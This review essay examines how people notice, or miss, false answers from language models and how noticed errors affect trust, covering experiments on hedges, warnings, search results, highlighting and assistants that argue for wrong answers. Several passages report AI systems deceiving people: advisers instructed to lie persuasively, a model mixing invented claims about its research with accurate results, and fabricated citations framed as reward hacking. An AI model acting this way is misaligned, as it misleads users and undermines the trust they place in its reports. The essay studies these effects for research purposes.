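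Hedges help readers only if they mark the right sentences. GPT-4 added them to sound and flawed chains alike, so readers could not use them to find the error. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested hedges that did carry information. They had 210 people judge whether an AI had picked the right piece in a recorded puzzle game. Among people who could not see the board, those who read only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong moves. Those who read a message that described the piece precisely and expressed doubt on exactly the wrong moves accepted 36% of them, and still accepted 74% of the correct moves. When the hedges followed the model's own poor estimate of its uncertainty, the doubt swayed people but did not improve their decisions.

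### Distrust may also lead people to report errors

Park and colleagues assigned the kind of error at random, but readers decided whether to flag one, so the gap between 1.99 and 3.12 is a correlation. Noticing an error may have lowered trust, but readers who already distrusted the system may also have been quicker to say that its reasoning was wrong. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they measured detection rather than assigning it.

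The flag rates for the clean chains are good evidence that the second process happens. Readers flagged 4% of the clean chains that reached the verdict most people share and 27% of those that reached the opposite verdict. The researchers checked both sets against the same criteria, so the extra flags most likely came from people who disliked the conclusion and assumed the argument was faulty.

Disliking the verdict might at least have made people read more carefully. Readers did flag more hallucinations when the verdict was the opposite one (78% against 51%). However, d′ was about 1.4 with the opposite verdict and about 1.8 with the majority one, so these readers were no better at telling sound chains from flawed ones. They were more willing to report an error in either. (The 1.8 is imprecise, since 4% of a group of about 100 is only four people.)

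Disagreement can explain part of the gap in trust. People flagged more errors in chains with the opposite verdict, so, assuming equal groups, these chains make up about 60% of the flagged chains but only about 36% of the others. If trust had depended only on the verdict, people who flagged an error would still have averaged about 2.3 and those who did not about 2.7, a difference of roughly a third of the actual gap. The rest needs another explanation, and the correlation between flagging and trust was almost as strong within each verdict (−.41 and −.42) as overall (−.45).

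Readers' existing attitudes to AI may also explain some of the lower trust. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Of these, 1,230 had filled in a questionnaire about AI a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated study. Those with more negative attitudes caught more of the wrong figures but also wrongly changed more of the correct ones. Since the questionnaire came first, the errors in the task cannot have caused the attitudes. The sceptics were still more accurate overall, so their distrust was useful here. If Park and colleagues' participants were similar, the readers who flagged an error included more sceptics, who would have given low trust ratings even to a chain without errors.

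Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the researchers formed the two groups after the readers had seen the chains. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) explain why in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, using an imaginary trial of a civics class. The class is meant to make pupils more likely to vote, and it also makes some of them more interested in politics. Suppose a researcher compares only the pupils whose interest was low at the end. Those who took the class are unusually hard to interest in politics, while those who didn't take it include many whose interest the class would have raised. The class could then appear to reduce voting. This kind of bias can go in either direction and be of any size.

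Comparing readers who missed an error with everyone who read a clean chain is the same mistake. Readers who miss an error are probably more trusting or less attentive than average. They might have trusted a clean chain more than 3.23, in which case the error lowered their trust somewhat even though they didn't report noticing it. The finding that unnoticed errors leave trust intact is therefore less secure than the similar averages make it look.

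Comparing whole groups avoids the problem. Readers of a chain with a hallucination differed from readers of a clean chain only by chance and by what they read, so the planted detail caused the 1.01-point drop in their trust. It also raised the share who flagged an error by 50.5 percentage points, from 15.5% to 66%. If hallucinations lowered trust only among the additional people who flagged something, their trust must have fallen by an average of 1.01 / 0.505, or about 2 points. The same calculation gives about 1.6 points for omissions and 1.7 for contradictions.

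| Compared with clean chains | Rise in share who flagged an error | Fall in average trust | Implied fall per additional flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 23.5 points | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| Contradiction | about 53 points | about 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Hallucination | 50.5 points | 1.01 | 2.0 |

These estimates, which are also not in the paper, use the random assignment that the split ignores. They are probably too high, because they assume that a planted error has no effect on readers who don't report it. Still, it is hard to see how an invented detail could lower a reader's trust unless it struck them as wrong, or at least odd, since they got no feedback and never saw the system again. So it is reasonable to believe that noticing an error lowers trust, but the 1.13-point gap is a poor guide to how much.

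### What the readers were asked to do

Asking people whether the reasoning contains an error prompts them to look for one, and chatbot users rarely see such a question. Detection and false-alarm rates are therefore likely to be higher in the experiment than in ordinary use. Park and colleagues found that changing the instructions to an AI checker greatly changed its results. When they asked only whether a chain contained an error, the checker found 31% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean chains. When they gave it definitions of the three errors, it found 79% of the omissions with the same false-alarm rate. When they told it to look for missing premises in particular, it found 90% but flagged half of the clean chains. People may not react as a model does, but a question about errors could also change what they notice and how readily they object.

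The order of the questions may also have enlarged the gap in trust. Participants who had just said the reasoning was wrong would look inconsistent if they then said the system needed no human review. Asking about trust first would have avoided this, but the trust rating might then have influenced the answer about errors. Park and colleagues used one order throughout, though they could have randomised it and compared the two.

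The hallucinations were also unusually easy to check, because readers had the picture in front of them and could see at a glance if the chain mentioned a person who wasn't there. Even so, a third of readers flagged nothing. In a study by Beck and colleagues, participants corrected 82% of the figures with a wrong digit, which they could likewise check against a table on the screen, but only 31% of those that broke the accounting rules given in the tutorial, which took some understanding to spot.

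Moral judgment is another special case because most people have an opinion about whether an act is wrong before they read the argument, so they can judge the system by its verdict. Someone who asks about a drug dose or a date often has no opinion to compare the answer with. The strong link between agreement and trust may be weaker there, and the reader has fewer reasons to be suspicious.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested trust on questions with factual answers, using errors the model had made itself. They gave high school graduates hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian university entrance exam, along with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Those who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the correct ones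 and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75% of the correct answers and the same 54% of the wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, but there is no sign that reading the reasoning helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

Park and colleagues' readers flagged two thirds of the hallucinations. The contrast with this experiment probably has more to do with what the readers knew than with planted errors being artificial. Among participants who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of the answers correctly, while those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Planted errors are still probably easier to spot than a model's own, because each was a single local change to an otherwise sound argument. A model's own argument may rest on a misreading of the problem, which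 makes it wrong from the start but consistent throughout.

None of this shows what readers do after they notice something, since rating one's trust has no consequences for the rater. *Is That Clear?* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour. Its participants read language model responses with planted violations and could request changes. The researchers asked whether they had noticed the specific problem and whether they had only suspected that something was wrong. Participants agreed with the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they had noticed the problem, compared with 92% when they hadn't and 90% when they had only a suspicion.

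The last figure suggests that vague unease does little to stop people accepting a false answer, and that they need to know what is wrong before they reject it. But the researchers again did not assign participants to these groups at random, and someone who has decided to reject a paragraph may be more inclined to say afterwards that they saw the problem. To measure the effect of noticing, researchers would have to control it, for example by pointing out the error to a random half of the readers.

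## Experiments that tried to help people notice false answers

Several experiments have tested ways to help people notice false answers, such as warnings, web searches, coloured highlighting and expressions of doubt. When experimenters assign the help at random, sceptical people spotting more errors can't explain a difference in trust between the groups, though it could in the reasoning-chain experiment.

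An aid meant to help people notice false answers could affect whether they recognise one, whether they accept it, and what they think of the system that gave it. Few of the experiments measured all three.

### How well people judge answers without help

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell without help whether a model's answer is right. In the first part of the study, 122 of the 301 participants each read 40 answers with explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned to their answers. The participants never saw the models' probabilities.

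One measure of how well estimates separate right answers from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The participants' estimates gave 59% to 60%, and the models' own probabilities gave 75% to 78%. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for the participants and about 1 for the models. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained considerable information about errors that participants could not get from the text.

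Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling whether it was right. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. As a result, the models got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone who expected the accuracy of everyday use would have overestimated it. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

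In the second part of the study, the answers opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the trials in which the phrase matched the model's confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but the answers they chose themselves did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions, so knowing that an answer was doubtful was of limited use to people who had no better one.

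### Better judgement or more doubt

An aid can make people accept fewer false answers by helping them tell true answers from false ones, which researchers call *discernment*, or by making them doubt every answer, which is *general suspicion*. In signal detection terms, the first increases people's sensitivity, and the second changes their threshold for accepting an answer.

Suppose a reader sees 100 true and 100 false answers, and two aids each cut the number of false answers the reader accepts from 60 to 40.

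| | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Judged correctly, of 200 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80 | 60 | 120 | 0.59 |
| Aid that improves discernment | 80 | 40 | 140 | 1.10 |
| Aid that causes general suspicion | 63 | 40 | 123 | 0.59 |

In an experiment that showed people only false answers, the two aids would look equally good. They differ in the column for true answers, where the reader loses 17 to general suspicion. That loss grows as models improve. If only 5 answers in 100 were false, the suspicious reader would reject about 16 more true answers for every additional false answer rejected.

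### A warning label

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a warning on 419 Americans. For each general-knowledge question, they had GPT-3.5 write a true answer, a version with a subtle fabrication (a *minor* hallucination) and one with a glaring fabrication (a *major* one). In one set, something white became "pale violet" in the minor version and neon green in the major one. The study is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in 2023.

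Each person read 18 answers (six true, six with minor hallucinations and six with major ones) and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer that responses might contain inaccurate information, modelled on ChatGPT's own warning. People who saw it rated 57% of major hallucinations as inaccurate, compared with 48% among those who didn't, and 32% of minor ones, compared with 25%. Both groups gave true answers almost the same average rating (4.00 with the warning and 3.98 without it), so the warning helped people tell false answers from true ones.

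That is a little surprising, since the same line appeared on every answer and didn't show which were false. It presumably led people to read more carefully or to use knowledge they already had. If so, it could do little for someone who knows nothing about the subject, and people may also stop noticing a line that never changes.

The warning's effect on acceptance is less clear. Participants could click buttons to like, dislike or share each answer. The warning made them click dislike on false answers more often, but did not change how often they liked or shared them. These clicks are a weak measure of acceptance, since people share things for many reasons and can act on an answer without liking it. Nahar and colleagues did not ask how much participants trusted the system.

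### Search results beside the answer

In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 Americans did a similar task and also rated the model overall. Each person judged nine answers by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, three of them true, three with minor hallucinations and three with major ones. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for the question. A third group ran the search themselves, starting from an editable query that the researchers had typed in. About nine in ten of the search results the researchers examined contained a correct answer.

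The table compares these ratings with those from the warning experiment. The last two columns show how much higher people rated true answers than false ones, so a larger difference means better discernment.

| Average accuracy rating (1–5) | True | Minor | Major | True minus minor | True minus major |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 | 0.69 | 1.42 |
| Warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 | 0.87 | 1.70 |
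| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 | 1.34 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 | 1.53 |

Both kinds of search helped people recognise false answers, and neither made them doubt true ones. People who searched for themselves rated true answers higher than the other two groups did. Supplied results didn't raise ratings of true answers, although they were just as relevant and as often correct. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people are wary of evidence a system offers for its own answer. Minor hallucinations remained hard to catch, and even people with search results rated them above the midpoint of the scale on average.

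At the end, participants rated the model's competence, reliability, likability and helpfulness, and their willingness to use it again. The average rating was 3.55 without search results, 3.34 with supplied results and 3.33 when participants ran their own searches. Both drops were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they were statistically significant, and participants had been randomly assigned to the three conditions.

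Searching also took effort, which may have put people in a worse mood. Still, the size of the drop fits the idea that people judged the model by the errors they recognised. Averaged over all nine answers, accuracy and overall ratings both fell by 0.21 with supplied results, while with people's own searches accuracy ratings fell by 0.15 and overall ratings by 0.22.

Two thirds of the answers in this experiment were false. If nine in ten had been true and the ratings for each kind of answer had stayed the same, the average accuracy rating would have barely changed with supplied results (down 0.02) and risen by about 0.13 with people's own searches. An aid that lowers trust in a bad model could therefore raise it in a good one, as it should. None of the experiments covered here tested this prediction.

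### Wrong measurements in a search for a car

Accuracy ratings don't show what people would do with an answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 tool cut the time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the first four pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time.

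The researchers chose the fifth pair because the model often got it wrong. For one car, it tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, when participants needed the space with the seats folded down. On this pair, 93% of the people using the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the model.

Of the 51 people who used the model, 47% chose the right car, but that figure overstates how vigilant they were. The model gave 27 of them a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 received accurate answers, often because they had asked about one measurement at a time, and all of them chose the right car. Nobody caught the error, and people avoided it only when the way they happened to phrase the question kept it from appearing.

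Afterwards, both groups rated the reliability of their results about equally (p = .91), and those who had used the model were much happier with the experience (4.4 out of 5, against 3.1). This would be expected if a hallucination affects trust like an unnoticed miss. But the rating covered all five pairs, so even someone who caught the one mistake might have forgiven it after four good answers.

In a second experiment, with 120 people and three pairs of cars, everyone used a search tool built on GPT-3, an even older model. One group saw plain text. Another saw a red background on every measurement to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red marks and green ones on the remaining measurements.

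| | Plain text | Red marks only | Red and green marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice on the pair the model got wrong | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Reliability rating (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Rating of the experience (1–5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

With two cars to choose from, random guessing would have been right half of the time. People who read plain text did worse than that because the wrong measurements pointed to the wrong car.

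The marks improved discernment, judging by how often people checked the model's answers. Among people who saw the marks and began by asking the model for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did when it was wrong. Among those who began the same way but saw plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up at all on either pair.

Spatharioti and colleagues, however, had made the marks unusually informative. They gave the model the true measurements in advance for every query except the first on the last pair of cars, so red marks appeared mostly where there was an error, and anyone who asked again got the correct figures. In ordinary use, true figures would sometimes be marked red and false ones left unmarked, and a second query might repeat the mistake. Even under these favourable conditions, more than four in ten people chose the wrong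 car.

None of the differences in the reliability ratings was significant, although the drop with red marks alone came close (p = .06). This doesn't show that helping people notice errors leaves trust unchanged. With about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of 0.2, roughly what Nahar and colleagues found with search results. People may also give a system some credit for pointing out its own weak spots, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

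### Doubt that is not tied to errors

A model can also express doubt in words. This helps more when the doubt appears where the errors are. It did in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, and the precise hedges helped people reject wrong moves.

In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), researchers showed 68 people six short factual questions, each with a model's answer and its reasoning. The reasoning was sound for three questions and flawed for the other three. It ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one expressing doubt, or neither. Each ending appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, so the expressed doubt had no connection with errors. After every question, participants accepted or rejected the answer and rated their trust in the system as a whole.

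| | Answers accepted | Trust in the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain ending | 96% | 3.95 |
| No such ending | 91% | 3.76 |
| Doubtful ending | 84% | 3.55 |
| Sound reasoning | 94% | 3.87 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.64 |

An expression of doubt thus lowered both acceptance and trust, and one of certainty raised them, though neither gave any information about the quality of the reasoning. The expressions made participants generally more or less suspicious. The drop in acceptance may have done only harm. Sun and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer is no in both versions, but the flawed reasoning first places Miami in California. If all the questions worked like this, no participant saw a false answer, and every rejection was a mistake.

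People reacted to flawed reasoning, which again suggests that recognised errors lower trust. But it made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when people clicked a button. Only about 23 people saw each format, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, studied stated doubt together with citations, some of which led to a real but unrelated web page. Their pilot study had only six participants, who answered a total of 240 quiz questions with a chatbot's help. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot's answer began with "I'm not sure", and 30% of the time otherwise. When they opened a source, they accepted the answer 58% of the time if the source was relevant and 16% of the time if it was not.

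Sohn and colleagues also report that doubt reduced acceptance more when the citation was unrelated (from 60% to 50%) than when it was relevant (from 63% to 57%). With 60 answers in each condition, those drops amount to six answers and four, a difference of only two. The published averages also seem inconsistent. They imply that when people did not open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, even though they should hardly have been able to tell the two kinds of citation apart without looking.

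Half of the chatbot's answers were false, but the study did not report results separately for true and false answers. A true answer can have an irrelevant citation, so the study shows that people respond to what they find in a source, but not whether they ended up with fewer false beliefs. It also did not measure trust in the chatbot. The most useful result is that stated doubt may lead people to check an answer, which is better than just rejecting it because a check can also confirm that the answer is true.

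### How often current models make things up

Most of these experiments used models that are now well out of date, and in some the researchers had asked the model for false answers. As of late 2026, fabrication rates depend heavily on the task and the model.

Invented citations have declined most steeply. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites earlier findings that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 gave in answer to academic queries were fabricated, as were 18% of those from GPT-4. *NitiBench+* (November 2026) reported a test in which models cited sections of Thai law from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and made up none of them. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 each made up one, out of 3,692 and 4,940 respectively. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each made up 0.2% of theirs. Weaker models still did badly. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made up 19% even with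 a search tool available, which it rarely or never used. Even when a cited section exists, it may not support the point.

Models also do well when they only have to choose from sources they are given. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models picked citations from a list of papers, and the worst model cited something not on the list 1.2% of the time.

Models still make many false statements on other tasks. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page of test results, includes a deliberately hard test of factual recall. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly and scores 46. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model gets about 22% wrong and declines to answer about 10%. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), models read images of Indian outpatient prescriptions. GPT-5.6 made up an average of 2.95 entries per run, about one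 of which concerned the medicines themselves. Claude Opus 5 made up an average of 3.69.

This unevenness can mislead users. Someone who checks a hundred citations from a model and finds them all real has learned little about how well it reads a prescription.

### Whether rarer errors are harder to notice

People who search for something rare tend to overlook it when it appears. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this *prevalence effect* among people who label images of cells. When few of the cells are cancerous blast cells, they answer "no" more readily and miss more of the blast cells. People who read chatbot answers could easily miss false ones in the same way when false answers are rare.

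If the effect carries over, the experiments above overstate how well people detect errors in everyday use. False answers made up two thirds of the material in both the warning and the search experiments. A reader who sees one false answer in a hundred would probably catch a smaller share of the false answers.

The most relevant experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code by itself. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks did not catch. Although the researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, participants resolved only 28 of the 71 faults that the checks did not catch. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed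 such a fault, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

When a hidden fault came straight after a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24. When one task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. A single success may have been enough to make them relax. The comparison is fragile because the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the share of people who caught the fault ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The difference remained significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this, but it needs testing in a larger study.

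Rare errors may also be harder to notice because accurate material around them can lend them credibility. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a single case, in which Claude Fable 5 gave its user accurate tables of results and three invented claims about how the research worked, all in the same tone. The user found the problem by pressing the model on inconsistencies and going back to the source documents. Developers are also likely to remove the most obvious errors first, which would leave the subtle ones.

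However, there is some evidence that a better model's errors may be easier to notice in one respect, because more of them come with an expression of doubt. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests, some of them impossible to fulfil. In the three models that hallucinated least, 29% of the remaining hallucinations included some hedging, compared with 4% in the two oldest models. Most of the three models' hallucinations still came without any hedge, and across all 17 models the link between fewer hallucinations and more hedging was just short of significance (p = .06).

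No experiment here varied how often a chatbot was wrong while keeping its errors equally hard to spot, so it is unknown how much less readers notice errors just because they are rarer. Even if this effect is large, better models should still mislead people less. Suppose an older model makes 100 false claims in 1,000 and its readers notice half of them, while a newer one makes 10 and its readers notice a fifth. The share that goes unnoticed rises from 50% to 80%, but the number falls from 50 to 8. Trust could still increase more than reliability does. If readers judge the models by the errors they notice, 50 from the older and 2 from the newer, the newer one will seem 25 times as reliable when it is only ten times as reliable.

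## The consistently wrong assistant: trust with and without feedback

If people judge a language model by the errors they notice, a model that is wrong every time could keep their trust as long as they never find out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Some participants had four conversations with an assistant that argued for the wrong answer each time, then a fifth in which they could accept or reject its advice. Those who saw the correct answer after every conversation took the advice less often than people whose assistant had been right. Those who did not see it took the advice about as often as people whose assistant had been right.

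### Five conversations and three track records

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students at an American university answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody in a canoe drops a rock overboard (it falls). Jones and colleagues had picked questions that people often get wrong, and the students were right 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

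Each student then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor" and answered them again. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, allowed it to lie and asked it to win the student's trust. Conversations averaged six messages and just over a minute. In the instructions, the researchers warned students that the adviser might not always be correct, but did not say that it was a language model.

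The first four conversations established the assistant's track record, which differed across three groups of students. The accurate assistant argued for the correct answer four times, the mixed assistant twice and the inaccurate assistant never. In the fifth conversation, all three assistants argued against the student's original answer. Acceptance here means that the student switched to the assistant's answer.

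For the first four conversations, the researchers chose two questions the student had got right and two the student had got wrong, in each case the ones answered with the most confidence. Every assistant therefore agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. The accurate assistant confirmed the two right answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while the inaccurate assistant did the opposite.

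In Experiment 1, the screen showed the correct answer after each conversation, much as it flashed green or red after each trial in the gauge experiment. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 new students but gave no feedback. The two experiments took place at different times, so a difference between them might have come from the students rather than the feedback. Experiment 3 therefore randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It left out the mixed assistant, and about half of the students saw a one-line message instead of having a conversation. The table covers only the conversations.

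| Acceptance in the fifth conversation | Accurate assistant | Mixed assistant | Inaccurate assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, students accepted the accurate assistant's answer significantly more often than the inaccurate one's in both experiments. Without feedback, the assistant's accuracy made no significant difference. In Experiment 3, acceptance was ten points higher for the inaccurate assistant, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = .35). Experiment 2 alone would be less convincing because acceptance was close to 90% in every group, which left little room for a difference to show, but Experiment 3 does not have that problem.

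It is less clear how finely students can judge an assistant, even with feedback. In Experiment 1, acceptance of the mixed assistant fell between acceptance of the other two, but neither difference was quite significant (p = .09 and p = .08).

### Why acceptance was lower in Experiment 3

Acceptance without feedback was about 90% in Experiment 2 and less than half that in Experiment 3. Most of this drop probably comes from how the researchers chose the fifth question.

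| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth question | One the student was very unsure of | The right answer the student was surest of |
| Average confidence beforehand | 21% and 23% | 95% |
| Assistant's answer | True for about half of the students | Always false |
| Switches expected by chance | about 40% | about 3% |

The last row comes from a formula that Jones and colleagues use as a baseline. If c is the student's confidence as a proportion, then

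chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

Under the formula, a person's probability of switching falls from .50 with no confidence to about .40 at 21% confidence, about .03 at 95%, and zero at certainty.

Against this baseline, the 61% acceptance rate for the inaccurate assistant's answer in Experiment 1 is significantly above chance. This is odd, because the students had just seen the assistant get all four previous questions wrong. When a question has only two possible answers, advice that is always wrong is as useful as advice that is always right, because one can do the opposite. Jones and colleagues suggest that a well-made argument may distract people from a poor track record. The students also had almost no opinion of their own on this question. Over the first four conversations, where they had firm opinions, their acceptance of the inaccurate assistant's answers when it disagreed with them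 fell from 56% to 35%, and it rose again only on this question.

Accepting the last answer also had different consequences. In Experiment 1 it did little harm, since 51% of students were right before the last conversation and 47% after it. In Experiment 3 every student who accepted the assistant's answer gave up a correct one, usually one they had been nearly certain of.

### Feedback can raise trust as well as lower it

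In Experiment 3, both assistants' last answers were false. Feedback reduced acceptance of the inaccurate assistant's last answer from 48% to 21% but raised acceptance of the accurate assistant's from 38% to 67%. Jones and colleagues tested the overall pattern, not each change separately, but with about 50 students in each group, both changes are roughly three standard errors, more than chance would normally produce. Averaged over the two assistants, students accepted 44% of the false answers with feedback and 43% without it.

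Students therefore learned from feedback which assistant to believe, but didn't get better at recognising a false answer. Knowing which assistant to believe is useful if a good track record predicts the next answer, as it usually would outside the laboratory, but the experiment deliberately removed that link. A person who has checked a model many times and found it right may be easier to mislead when it is wrong.

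Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) reported a similar result for human advisers in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, where they found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

The first half of the conclusion is well supported. In a fourth experiment, 263 American adults recruited online discussed questions either with GPT-5 or with another participant who had the same instructions to persuade. When GPT-5 disagreed with people in the first conversation, before it had any track record, 83% accepted its answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser in the same position.

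The second half is more doubtful. Everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback, and acceptance of the accurate version of GPT-5 rose only from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, a rise that was not significant. But most of the answers it argued for in the first conversations were true, compared with half in the last, so the comparison understates the gain somewhat. When Jones and colleagues used the mixed assistant's first conversations as the starting point instead, acceptance rose from 74% to 90% (p = .04), although another version of the comparison was not significant. Together with the 29-point rise in Experiment 3, this suggests that a good record increases trust when there is room for it to grow.

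Track record also mattered more for GPT-5 than for human advisers. After two wrong answers in four, 55% of participants accepted GPT-5's last answer, compared with 90% after none. For human advisers the figures were 45% and 51%, not a significant difference. People may expect past performance to predict future performance better for a machine than for a person. Or human advisers may have got little credit for being right because they gave poor reasons. When they argued for a true answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's.

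### What people noticed on their own

Students without feedback could still detect some falsehoods. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, when the assistant disagreed with the student, the student accepted its answer 88% of the time if it was true and 54% if it was false. The assistant had no track record yet, so trust from earlier conversations cannot explain the gap. The first conversations without feedback in Experiment 3 showed no clear gap (65% and 59%), but across the first conversations of all four experiments, 82% of people accepted true answers from a language model and 60% accepted false ones.

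Some people evidently recognised a falsehood, or at least found the case for it weak. It may also be easier to argue well for a true answer, and the models did use more mathematics and scientific principles when arguing for one. The advantage of true answers disappeared in Experiment 3, where the one-line messages gave no argument. In the first four rounds without feedback, students accepted 25% of the true messages that contradicted them and 32% of the false ones. After a conversation, the figures were 81% and 48%. Discussion increased acceptance of true answers far more than of false ones, but students were still more likely to accept a falsehood after discussing it than after just reading it.

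The advantage also depended on how sure people were of their own answer beforehand. Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate it at about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident and about one point for those who were 50% confident. People could resist a falsehood mainly when they already had firm beliefs about the subject, and those who were both confident and right resisted most.

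One reason the students did not come to distrust the inaccurate assistant may be that they noticed few of its failures. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when an assistant contradicted them, students rejected about 47% of the inaccurate assistant's answers and about 17% of the accurate assistant's. Each assistant contradicted the student twice, so the average student rejected about 0.9 answers from the inaccurate assistant and 0.3 from the accurate one. The inaccurate assistant's other two falsehoods matched things the student already firmly believed, so students were unlikely to catch them. As far as the students could tell, an assistant that was always wrong differed from one that was always right by only about 0.6 rejected answers over four conversations.

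Students can also reject an answer without detecting an error. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. They may have needed someone else to confirm that it was. If so, the drop in trust among readers who flagged an error in the reasoning-chain experiment may not last. Those readers rated their trust immediately after flagging the error, with the faulty argument still in mind, whereas the students had to decide whether to believe the assistant about something new.

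After the last conversation, the students rated how often the assistant said incorrect things and how likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation. Their ratings suggest that they had some idea of the assistant's quality.

| Average rating (1–7) | Accurate | Mixed | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often wrong, feedback (Experiment 1) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often wrong, no feedback (Experiment 2) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
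| Would follow its advice, feedback (Experiment 1) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Would follow its advice, no feedback (Experiment 2) | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Without feedback, students rated the accurate assistant as making errors significantly less often than the other two. They could not tell an assistant that had been wrong twice from one that had been wrong four times, and their willingness to follow advice did not differ significantly between assistants. Their behaviour in the last conversation did not reflect the difference in accuracy they had noticed.

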